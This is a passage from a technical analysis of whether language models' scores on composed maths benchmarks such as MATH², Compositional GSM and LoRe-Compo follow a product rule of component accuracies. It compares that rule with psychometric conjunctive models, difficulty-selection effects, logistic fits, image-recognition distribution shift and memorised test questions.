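| Accuracy on each component inside the question | φ | Difficulty term | Dependence term | Combination factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
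| 70% | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 74% | 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Three of these models fail a tenth of the questions on which they get both components right, and the other two never fail such questions, but their scores don't distinguish the two groups. Testing more models doesn't help, because each new score adds three unknowns. Even if the terms were the same for every model, the scores would determine only the product of the terms.

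The combination factor can't exceed 1, so a score above the product must have another cause, such as easier components, successes that coincide, or questions that don't need both skills. The scores also set a minimum for the factor. If the components are no harder or easier inside the question, P(both) can't exceed 70% in this example, so a composed accuracy of 49% requires a combination factor of at least 0.49/0.70, or 0.70. An exact match with the product therefore allows any combination factor from 0.70 to 1. For a model with 95% accuracy on each component, the minimum is 0.95. A match thus narrows the range more for a strong model, although small departures from the product are then hard to distinguish from sampling error.

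### The same problem in educational testing

Psychologists who design tests for people worked on this problem before language models existed. Whitely (1980), who later published as Embretson, proposed a model in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* in which a person's chance of answering a test question correctly is the product of their chances of succeeding at each of its components. Such models are called conjunctive because a person must succeed at every component to answer correctly.

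*Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006) gives the chance of succeeding at component k as 1/(1 + e^−(θₖ − bₖ)), where θₖ is the person's ability on that component and bₖ is the component's difficulty in that question. If ability exceeds difficulty by 0.85 on each of two components, both chances are 70% and the product is 49%. The formula separates ability from difficulty, so unlike a single accuracy per skill, it can represent a component that is harder in one question than in another.

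Whitely tested the approach on verbal analogies, such as "hot is to cold as wet is to what?" People first answered ordinary multiple-choice analogies. Later, they saw the same analogies without the answer options and had to state the rule (here, opposites). They also had to choose the answer when given the correct rule. This last task closely resembles the one in Hosseini and colleagues' chained word problems where the model answers the second problem with the first answer filled in.

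With results for both components and the whole question, researchers can also estimate the combination factor, which Embretson and Yang call a, and the chance of answering the whole question after failing at least one component, which they call g. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 49 pass both components, and 44 of those also get the whole question right. Then a is 44/49, or about 0.90. If 5 of the other 51 attempts also get the whole question right, g is about 0.10. The total is 49 right answers, exactly what the product rule predicts for two independent skills with 70% accuracy each. The total matches even though combining fails about a tenth of the time, because the 5 right answers after a failed component offset the 5 failures to combine.

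Embretson and Yang also describe attempts to estimate the components from whole-question results alone. Some succeeded where earlier research already predicted how hard each component would be. In a test of abstract reasoning, for example, the number and level of rules in a puzzle predicted its demands on working memory, and the researchers assumed that a second component was equally hard in every puzzle. Those assumptions provided information missing from the scores. MATH² has no comparable theory of how difficulty varies across its questions.

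The DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") model is a simpler conjunctive model that treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks. People who have every skill a question needs answer it correctly unless they slip, and everyone else gets it right only by guessing. A language model with all-or-nothing skills would also produce the square relationship. If it had mastered 70% of skills and never slipped or guessed, it would score 70% on single-skill questions spread evenly over the skills. If there were many skills, it would have both skills in about 49% of random pairs. So we can't tell from the square relationship whether a language model is fairly reliable at every skill or has mastered some and lacks the rest.

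Guessing matters more in multiple-choice tests than in questions that require an exact answer. *Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning* (Ramírez, Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) adds a guessing rate, g, for each question to a later version of Embretson's model, which makes the predicted accuracy g + (1 − g) × the product. A guessing rate of 10% would raise a product of 49% to 54%. The extended model also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test-takers. It fitted answers to 27 figure puzzles better than the earlier version did, so the plain product seems to have been too simple for those puzzles.

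Hefferman and Koedinger (1997), in *The Composition Effect in Symbolizing*, directly compared composed algebra questions with their parts by giving word problems to 79 ninth-grade students near Pittsburgh. In one problem, Ann is 800 yards from a dock and rows towards it for m minutes at 40 yards per minute. Students had to write an expression for her distance from the dock, which is 800 − 40m. The decomposed version asks for Ann's distance from the dock after she has rowed y yards, which is 800 − y, and separately for the distance she rows in m minutes, which is 40m. The researchers marked this version correct only if both answers were right, so its score estimates P(both) without assuming independence.

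According to LearnLab's *Composition Effect Kao Roll*, a later project description, the students' success rate on the full problems was below the product of their success rates on the parts. One suggested cause is that the number of possible steps grows rapidly as a problem becomes more complex. Another is that students may not know that they can treat a whole expression, such as 40m, like a single number. Under the second explanation, combining the parts would be a difficulty in itself, since a student could write both 800 − y and 40m and still be unable to substitute one into the other. The parts used the same story and numbers as the whole, so a change in the parts' difficulty is a less likely explanation than it would be for MATH².

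Other test models are compensatory, meaning strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. They add the abilities together, usually with weights, and convert the total into a chance of success. Suppose one student has 70% accuracy on each of two skills, and another has 95% on one and 22% on the other. On the ability scale in Embretson's model, their totals are almost the same, so a compensatory model with equal weights gives them nearly the same chance of answering a composed question. A conjunctive model with independent successes gives the first student 49% and the second 21%.

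Embretson and Yang argue that compensatory models are wrong for tasks done in stages, because skill at a later stage can't correct wrong information from an earlier one. This is convincing for chained questions but less so for fused ones, where a solver who is weak at geometry can sometimes put a figure on a coordinate grid and finish the problem with algebra. Compensatory models and the product rule can predict the same score for a language model that is about equally good at both skills. Their predictions differ most when a question pairs one of the language model's best skills with one of its worst.

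## Checking whether harder questions alone give the same curve

The main alternative explanation to the product rule is that MATH² questions are harder than MATH questions for reasons unrelated to pairing skills. That would easily explain why scores drop. The shape of the curve is harder to explain, but harder questions can produce a very similar curve, and on some tests they have.

### How the annotators selected for difficulty

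Annotators sorted the 813 questions that had survived the automatic checks into "good", "a bit too easy" and "wrong". Only the 210 good ones entered MATH². According to *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, "good" meant sufficiently difficult, which the annotators judged partly by how leading models approached the question. They also tended to pick questions that models had answered wrongly.

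Selection of this kind could produce the square relationship even if every question needs only one skill. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 one-skill questions, and annotators discard 41 of those 70 as too easy. The model then has 29 right out of the remaining 59, or 49%. A weaker model that solved 50 of the original 100 probably solved mostly easy ones. If 35 of its 50 are among the discarded questions, it has 15 right out of 59, or 25%. Both results match the squares of the original scores, 70% and 50%.

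The automatic checks may have had the opposite effect, making the question set easier. In a sample of 8,929 drafts, the procedure dropped 1,349 because the model's four final solutions all had different answers. The researchers did this to remove ambiguous questions, but it would also remove some that were clear and very hard. No one has published scores on the discarded questions, so the net effect on difficulty is unknown.

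### Hard questions that nobody built from skill pairs

MATH questions range in difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. Level 5 questions are a useful comparison because nobody wrote them by pairing skills. The researchers report Level 5 scores for four models, along with separate scores for the MATH² questions whose wording annotators changed and those they left unchanged. The squared scores in the table use each model's score across all five levels of MATH.

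| Model | Square of MATH score (%) | MATH Level 5 (%) | MATH², unaltered (%) | MATH², altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.8 | 49.7 | 57.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.1 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 55.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8 | 47.4 | 43.0 | 35.0 |

The four models' Level 5 scores are all within about 2 points of the square. They differ from it by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the same models' scores on the whole of MATH². So for these models, ordinary hard questions fit the square relationship slightly better than the MATH² questions in which it was first found. This is the strongest evidence against reading the MATH² result as a sign of composition.

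This comparison covers only four models, with MATH scores between 70% and 82%, and Level 5 scores might differ from the square of the MATH score for weaker models. Level 5 also makes up roughly a quarter of MATH, so the comparison is between the full benchmark and one part of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the other four levels must be about 84%, and the square of that is 71%, far above its Level 5 score. The match therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions in MATH, as does the match for MATH², which uses the same baseline.

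Level 5 questions may be hard because they too combine skills, as many competition problems do. Under the product rule, that would explain why Level 5 and MATH² scores are similar, but the rule would no longer closely match the MATH² scores. It predicts the square of a model's MATH score only if that score is the model's average accuracy on single skills, which can't be right if a quarter of MATH needs two. If all of Level 5 needs two skills and the rest of MATH needs one, GPT-4o's MATH score of 77.5% implies a single-skill accuracy of about 81%, since 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.81² is roughly 0.775. The product rule would then predict 66% on two-skill questions, but GPT-4o scores 58% on Level 5 and 60% on MATH².

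### How much depends on which questions were kept

The altered questions were much harder than the unaltered ones for every model in the table. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 58% to 30%, which raised its effective exponent from 1.7 to 3.7. GPT-4o's exponent rose from 1.7 to 2.7. Both groups of questions are supposed to need two skills, so the number of skills can't explain the difference.

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Questions* notes that the altered questions are harder than Level 5, but attributes the overall drop from MATH to MATH² to recombining skills. The unaltered questions better show the effect of recombination alone. Three of the four models score higher on them than on Level 5, and these scores are 2 to 6 points above the square.

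GPT-4o's overall score is near the square because annotators altered about 28% of the questions. It would have scored about 65% if they had altered none, and about 50% if they had altered all of them, assuming the rest became equally hard. Editing may not be the whole cause, because annotators chose which drafts to change. The sample of altered questions is also small, at about 60, so a score on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. But GPT-4 Turbo's 28-point difference between altered and unaltered questions is well beyond sampling error.

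The result also depends on which model wrote the questions. In the current version, GPT-4o correctly answers 69% of the questions written by Claude 3 Opus, 61% of those written by GPT-4 Turbo and 54% of those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The exponents are about 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 116 of the 210 questions, so its questions largely determine the overall result. The figures of 82% and 37% given earlier come from a different set of published scores.

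GPT-4o's 15-point difference could be chance, since it rests on only 51 questions from Claude and about 40 from Gemini. But all five models with published scores, including Gemini itself, scored 5 to 24 points lower on Gemini's questions than on Claude's. Annotators accepted 66% of the Gemini questions they reviewed and only 22% of Claude's. If they applied a similar standard of difficulty to both, Gemini's drafts were probably harder.

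### A baseline with the same mix of skills

A harder selection of skills from MATH is unlikely to explain why MATH² is hard. All five models in the current version of the comparison scored slightly higher on the matched sample of 2,983 MATH questions mentioned earlier than on MATH as a whole.

The matched sample is also a better baseline for the product rule than the full MATH score, because the argument for squaring applies to a model's average accuracy on the skills that the composed questions use. The squares, gaps and exponents below are calculated from the published scores.

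| Model | Matched MATH questions (%) | Square (%) | MATH² (%) | Gap (points) | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2 | 64.3 | 60.3 | −4.0 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.2 | 56.6 | 49.5 | −7.1 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4 | 69.5 | 64.8 | −4.7 | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 44.1 | 19.4 | 14.8 | −4.7 | 2.34 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 29.8 | 8.9 | 7.6 | −1.3 | 2.13 |

All five models now score below the square of the baseline. With the full MATH score as the baseline, GPT-4o and Mixtral were 0.2 points above the square and the other three were about 2 points below. Changing the baseline by 1 to 3 points turned a good fit into a consistent shortfall.

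None of the five gaps is clearly larger than sampling error could produce. All five are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the models answered the same questions. If the shortfall is real, errors in combining skills could explain it. The combination factor would then be about 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, assuming the other terms in the formula equal 1. Harder components could explain the shortfall equally well. The matched sample has the right mix of skill labels, but a modular arithmetic question from MATH may be much easier than the modular arithmetic in a question that annotators kept for its difficulty.

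### A curve with no composition in it

To test the difficulty explanation properly, it needs a curve of its own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide one. They describe each model m by a single capability, C, and each benchmark by a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the slope is steep.

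The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line, logit(score) = α(C − D). Writing one such equation for MATH and another for MATH² and eliminating C gives

logit Y = a + b × logit X,

where b is the slope of MATH² divided by the slope of MATH, and a is negative if MATH² is harder. Nothing in this equation refers to skills or to combining them.

Two models are enough to fix the two constants. GPT-4o, which fits the square best, and Mixtral, the weakest model in the table above, give a b of about 1.31 and an a of about −1.20. The other three models then serve as a test of the curve.

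| Model | MATH (%) | MATH², observed (%) | Square (%) | Logistic curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 41.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.4 |

The logistic curve fits GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Math-7B better, and the square fits Gemini 1.5 Pro better. Overall they fit about equally well, with an average error of 1.9 points for the logistic curve and 2.2 for the square.

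Difficulty alone could also explain a value of b above 1. MATH questions range from Level 1 to Level 5, while the annotators for MATH² removed questions they thought were too easy. The remaining MATH² questions should vary less in difficulty than those in MATH, which would make the slope steeper.

The two curves are hard to tell apart because the square is nearly a straight line on the logit scale. Its slope is 2/(1 + X), which falls from 1.57 at Mixtral's MATH score to 1.10 at Gemini's, so a line with a slope of 1.31 stays close to it. For MATH scores between 20% and 80%, the two predictions differ by at most about 2.3 points. Separating them would take around 1,800 questions per model, even if a and b were known exactly. Collecting scores from more models on the same 210 questions wouldn't help much.

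Unlike the logistic curve, the square has no constants to adjust, which is an advantage. The logistic curve could have fit a MATH² score of 40% or 75% for GPT-4o just as easily as 60%. If difficulty alone is responsible, it is a coincidence that the annotators' standard of difficulty put the scores near the square. This is some evidence for the square, but it would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the square in advance instead of noticing it after plotting the scores. The Level 5 results also show that the coincidence isn't especially unlikely, since it happened on questions that no one selected for this purpose.

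### Harder tests elsewhere

Image-recognition researchers have studied for years how scores on a test relate to scores on a harder version. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two standard tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. One was CIFAR-10, in which a program sorts small pictures into ten categories. A program that scored 85.6% on the original scored 73.1% on the new version, close to the square of its original score, 73.3%. Another fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, where the square is 78.3%. All seven programs in the main table scored within 2.3 points of the square, though for the best ones the original score must be raised to a power well above 2 to give the new score. The new pictures don't require a second skill that could explain these results.

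The same pattern did not appear on ImageNet, their other test. One older program's score fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while squaring the first score would give 31.9%. So a harder test produces the square only if the difference in difficulty is about the right size.

Recht and colleagues also showed that selection can easily change that size. They asked paid workers which pictures matched a category, then built three new versions of ImageNet from the same pool of pictures. All three contained correctly labelled pictures that most workers had recognised. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test for the version that best matched the original in how often workers picked its pictures, and 2 points higher for the version with the pictures they picked most often. The MATH² annotators deliberately selected difficult questions, so an effect of that size would not be surprising there.

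To explain why the old and new scores are so closely related, Recht and colleagues give each program one skill level, s, and each picture one difficulty, τ. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the difficulties on a test are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program's average accuracy is

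Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to the scores on two such tests gives a straight line, much like the logit line above. The researchers stress that they offer this as a simple illustration, not as the true explanation.

The same formula can approximate the square relationship, for example when an ordinary test has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and a harder one has μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.5. These values are invented and were chosen to give a curve close to the square.

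| Skill, s | Ordinary test (%) | Harder test (%) | Square of ordinary score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 84.9 |

Every question here depends on one ability, and the scores are within 2 points of the square from top to bottom.

Later work found the straight-line pattern in many other settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their scores on pairs of tests. For several pairs, a straight line on the transformed scale accounted for over 99% of the variation between models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared transformations and found that the logit fit slightly better than the others on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

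However, a close fit is only weak evidence about the cause. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted the ImageNet scores almost as well with two ordinary straight segments, and suggests that the normal-distribution formula may fit by coincidence. The same caution applies equally to the logistic curve for MATH² and to the square.

The pattern also has exceptions. In one of Miller and colleagues' comparisons, models that classified tissue samples from familiar hospitals with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on samples from a hospital absent from their training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stays curved, even after the transformation, when the data contain misleading cues that happen to correlate with the right answer.

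For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the errors were systematic, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A single capability number therefore doesn't fully describe a model's abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a similar curve for average scores and adds a minimum score to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. MATH² asks for exact answers, so it needs little or no adjustment for guessing.

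*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a direct test on mathematics. Twelve PhD students made small edits to 279 Level 5 questions so that the original method no longer worked. In one original question, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the harder version, the three present in a set order, and the first and second must sit next to each other, as must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which reduces the probability to 1/36.

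Eighteen models answered both versions. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored between 2 points above and 6 points below the square of their scores on the originals. Across all 18 models, the average distance from the square was 5.0 points, compared with 2.3 in the first version of MATH². Two of the strongest models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored more than 10 points below the square, and Claude 3 Opus scored 9 points above it.

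Making questions harder by a different method gave scores in the same region, but they fit the curve noticeably worse, which gives the product rule some support. The comparison isn't clean, because some of the edits may have added a skill, as the one about seating order arguably did. Huang and colleagues also found that models sometimes applied the method for the original question without checking whether it still worked. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors in a small sample to this. Such errors would lower scores more on slightly edited famous questions than on new questions from MATH².

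### When the MATH score is too high

The prediction X² also depends on X accurately measuring single-skill accuracy. MATH's questions and solutions have been public since 2021, so models may have seen the test questions in training. If a model with a true accuracy of 70% has memorised 10% of the questions, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%. This raises its predicted score on composed questions from 49% to 53%. The model would then appear to fall 4 points short even if it followed the product rule exactly on new questions.

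Memorisation can also create a false match. If a fifth of the composed questions need only one skill, the same model scores 53% on the full set, as in the earlier example of incidental skills. Its inflated MATH score also predicts 53%. The two errors cancel, so the result wrongly appears to show that the composed questions all need two skills.

The evidence of leakage is strong for some models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a 500-question sample of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On a test released in 2025, after the model, it completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed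 only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports results on truncated questions, where two Qwen2.5 models got 58% and 60% on MATH-500 but 0% and 3% on a 2025 competition.

These results affect how to read the later MATH² scores from He and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.7 points above the square of its MATH score. Neither audit covers that model, but it belongs to the same family. If its MATH score is inflated, its real single-skill accuracy is lower and the gap above the square is larger than 3.7 points. In that case, something other than the product rule would have to be raising its MATH² score, such as questions that don't need both skills or training on similar material.

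Huang and colleagues' data give an idea of how much the baseline can matter. Besides the hard edits, they made a simple variant of each question, usually by changing numbers, that the original method still solves. GPT-4o scored 67.0% on the originals, 62.0% on the simple variants and 39.4% on the hard edits. Its hard-edit score is 5.5 points below the square of its original score and 1 point above the square of its simple-variant score. Using the simple variants as the baseline also reduces Gemini 2.0 Flash's shortfall from 10.7 points to 1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 2.9 points below the square to 4.6 above it, which is a worse fit, but the average distance for the 18 models falls from 5.0 points to 3.9.

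Most of the drop from originals to simple variants comes from questions in MATH's training set, which developers are free to train on. MetaMath-13B, an extreme case, solved 32% of the training-set originals and 7% of their simple variants. MATH scores normally come from the test set, where the drop was smaller and uneven, so these figures probably exaggerate the inflation in X for most of the models tested on MATH².

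Overfitting can also happen without any leak, when developers keep whichever version of a model does best on a public test. Recht and colleagues looked for this in image recognition by comparing programs' scores on an old test and a new one. Each extra point on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If overfitting were the main cause of the lower scores on the new test, recent programs should have gained little on it, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. The square of a MATH score also rises by more than a point for each extra point on MATH when the score is above 50%. Since harder questions alone can produce the same pattern, a steep slope in the MATH² results is not evidence of composition.

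### Control sets that would separate the explanations

The published MATH² scores can't settle whether pairing skills or selecting hard questions produced the curve, but some fairly cheap additions to the experiment could:

- **One-skill questions from the same procedure.** A language model would write questions for a single skill, and the same annotators would edit them and keep the difficult ones. If models also scored near the square of their MATH scores on this set, the pairing of skills would be unnecessary to explain the curve. If they scored close to X, the difficulty explanation would be in serious trouble.
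- **Valid questions that annotators rejected as too easy.** Adding these back would show how much of the drop comes from selection. The unaltered questions are already above the square for three of the four models, so the full pool might be well above it.
- **Two-skill questions with easy components.** For a model with 95% accuracy on each component, the product rule predicts 90%. Researchers could vary the difficulty of the components and the number of skills separately. The product rule predicts a particular score for each combination, while a general measure of difficulty has to be fitted afresh to each set.
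- **A new baseline.** Rewriting MATH questions with different numbers, as Huang and colleagues did, would reduce the effect of memorised answers on X. The rewritten questions should have the same mix of skills as the composed ones.

To compare two-skill questions with one-skill questions fairly, a researcher needs to match the difficulty of each component. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the results of many models to estimate each question's overall difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Questions of equal difficulty on this scale have similar success rates by construction, so matching on it would remove the drop that the comparison was meant to explain. For a two-skill question that combines divisibility and digit sums, the researcher would have to find one-skill questions about as hard as its divisibility part and others about as hard as its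 digit-sum part. For fused questions like those in MATH², this means taking each question apart by hand.

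## Testing with questions built from known parts

Joining existing questions avoids most of the work of matching difficulty by hand, because an evaluator can measure a model's accuracy on each part at the same difficulty as in the combined question. A hard part lowers both the model's score on the combined question and the product of part scores used to predict it.

Joining questions still changes the task. The prompt is longer, and the model has to divide its effort between two problems and either use the first answer in the second problem or report both answers. Tests on chained problems and on unrelated pairs have found scores below the product of the component scores, but some of the largest shortfalls come from how researchers ran the tests.

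### Chained word problems

Compositional GSM, the test by Hosseini and colleagues, has 1,200 chains like the one about unicorns and lockers. Its problems come from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. To build a chain, the researchers replaced a number in the second problem with X, the answer to the first. They also changed that number in a short program that solves the second problem, then ran the program to get the new answer. They chose combinations where the new answer was a positive whole number close to the old one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then generated 16 solutions to each altered problem, and the researchers inspected any problem where fewer than four solutions agreed with the program.

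Each model answered the original problems (accuracy S₁), the altered problems with the number filled in (S₂) and the chains (S_comp). The gap is S_comp − S₁S₂, so a negative gap means the model scored lower on the chains than the product of its scores on the single problems. For a model with 90% accuracy on both sets of single problems, the product is 81% and the sampling error in the gap is about ±3 points, less than half the error in GPT-4o's comparison on the first version of MATH².

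Most of the models scored below the product. The gap was 2 to 12 times larger in cheaper models than in more expensive ones from the same family, even when their scores on single problems were similar. GPT-4o mini, for example, nearly matched GPT-4o on GSM8K but had a much larger gap. These ratios are imprecise, because a ratio of 12 could come from gaps of 12 points and 1 point, and sampling error could easily double or erase the 1-point gap. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

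Leaked test questions probably don't explain the shortfalls, since most models did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. The first problem also appears word for word in the chain, so a model that had memorised its answer could still use it.

The chain's accuracy can be split exactly into two factors:

S_comp = (accuracy on the first problem in the chain) × (accuracy on the second when the first is right).

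Suppose a model gets 90% on each of two problems alone, so the product is 81%. When the problems are chained, it gets the first right 86% of the time, and the second right 80% of the time when the first is right. Its score on the chain is then 69%, 12 points below the product. Most of this shortfall comes from the second problem, because the score would have been 77% if only accuracy on the first had fallen.

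Several of the real models lost accuracy on both factors. They missed details of the first problem, such as the word "each" or the phrase "per month", when the prompt also contained a second problem. They made similar mistakes on the second problem after solving the first correctly.

Hosseini and colleagues also put both problems in the prompt but gave the second its own number, so it no longer depended on the first. Models then solved the second problem almost as well as when it appeared alone. Their accuracy fell clearly only when they needed X, the answer to the first problem. Both prompts contain two problems, so the extra reading alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that using one result in another calculation was itself a source of error for these models, and so that their combination factor was below 1.

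Some of that drop may come from an unfamiliar format. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on GSM8K's training problems, its scores rose on both single problems and chains for the first 100 training steps. By step 400, the single-problem score was still rising but the chain score had fallen. This is a controlled example of the overfitting that the MATH² researchers suspected, though it used easier problems and only one model.

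Specialised maths training didn't remove the gap either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored above 80% on MATH and below 60% on the chains, although most MATH questions are much harder than two grade-school problems. The contrast is less surprising given Wu and colleagues' evidence that this family of models memorised MATH questions.

### Unrelated pairs and a measure without a sign

In the pairs made by Zhang and colleagues, the second question can be solved without the answer to the first. Their set of 250 pairs, called LoRe-Compo, uses each question in MATH-500 once. Eleven reasoning models answered every question and every pair eight times, which gave a separate accuracy for each question and each pair. The researchers could therefore compare the accuracy on each pair with the product of the accuracies on its two questions, instead of multiplying averages.

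Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on the two questions and A₁₂ is the accuracy on the pair, the rule says that ln A₁₂ = ln A₁ + ln A₂. The normalised deviation is

mean of |ln A₁₂ − (ln A₁ + ln A₂)| ÷ mean of |ln A₁ + ln A₂|,

with both means taken over the 250 pairs. It is 0 if every pair fits exactly. For a single pair with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56. If the model gets the pair right 49% of the time, the deviation is 0.134/0.580, or 0.23.

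The eleven models' deviations ranged from 0.49 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 2.37 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and six were above 1. Larger models did not consistently have smaller deviations. The deviation was 1.31 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.82 for the 8-billion one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current reasoning models don't follow the rule.

Because the measure uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether pairs scored above or below the product. In the example, an accuracy of 64% on the pair would give the same 0.23 as 49%. An overall deviation above 1 does give some information about direction, because a pair's accuracy can't exceed 100% and pairs above the product therefore can't produce such a deviation by themselves. The six models with deviations above 1 must have had some pairs below the product.

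Eight replies are also too few for this measure. Suppose a model answers every single question correctly with probability 0.8 and follows the product rule exactly, so its true accuracy on every pair is 0.64. In eight replies, it will often get five, six or seven right on a single question and four, five or six right on a pair. This chance variation alone produces a deviation of about 0.65, so Gemini's 0.49 is hardly evidence against the product rule. Reducing the deviation due to chance to 0.1 would take about 340 replies per question.

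Noise affects accurate models more, because their expected losses are small and the measure divides by them. If every question had a success rate of 0.95, chance alone would give a deviation of about 1.1. Noise may partly explain why larger models didn't score better, but it can't plausibly explain the 2.37 measured for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which got only 72% of MATH-500 right.

Pairs that a model never gets right are also a problem because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Zhang and colleagues state the accuracy law only for accuracies above 0, and their definition of the deviation gives no rule for zeros. The deviation depends on how zeros are handled. Suppose the model with 80% accuracy on every question failed ten of the 250 pairs on all eight tries. Replacing each 0 with 0.01 would raise its deviation by about 0.3, while replacing each with 1/16 would raise it by about 0.2.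 Leaving those pairs out would hide the worst failures.

An evaluator could test the same replies much better by subtracting A₁A₂ from A₁₂ for each pair and averaging the signed differences. Chance errors then mostly cancel, and the calculation still works when a score is zero. With eight replies, 250 pairs and success rates of 0.8, the average gap would have a margin of error of about ±3 points. The deviation is still useful for finding opposite errors that cancel in an average, but only with many more replies.

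One published example suggests what goes wrong in the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model has to count the possible assortments of six cookies from three kinds and find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. It solved each question in all eight replies when the question appeared alone, but solved the pair only a quarter of the time. In the reply shown, it gets the cookie question right, but then evaluates the polynomial at x = 1 as −1 instead of −10 and never checks the sum.

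The model had cut its reasoning short. It used an average of 2,177 and 3,547 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) on the two questions separately, but only 732 tokens in total on the pair. Across the models, reasoning on a pair was usually shorter than the combined reasoning on its parts.

Zhang and colleagues then trained this model on correct solutions in which the reasoning for a pair was about as long as the reasoning for its two parts combined. The model's deviation fell from 2.37 to 0.69, close to what noise alone would produce at 80% accuracy. The solutions came from a stronger model, so their length may not be the only reason for the improvement.

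### Less reasoning for each question

Li and colleagues studied this shortening with eight sets of questions, from one-word facts to competition mathematics. They put 3 to 20 unrelated questions from the same set into each prompt. As in the Claude Opus 5 result described earlier, their main test used only questions that a model had always solved when asked them one at a time. As the prompts grew, accuracy on these questions fell in every set except the two that need little reasoning.

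They also ran all the questions in random groups of six, including those the models sometimes got wrong. The table shows results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the difficulty term for two questions in such a prompt, which is the amount by which the product of their accuracies shrinks.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with six per prompt (%) | Change in tokens per question | Difficulty term for two questions |
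|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1 | 23.6 | −81% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.7 | 32.1 | −76% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5 | 51.8 | −67% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2 | 79.2 | −36% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5 | 88.7 | −18% | 0.98 |

The first model falls to about random guessing, while Claude Opus 5 loses less than a point. Claude Opus 5's 7-point drop in the main test was measured with ten questions per prompt. The models that reduced their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy, but the models in the table differ in many other ways.

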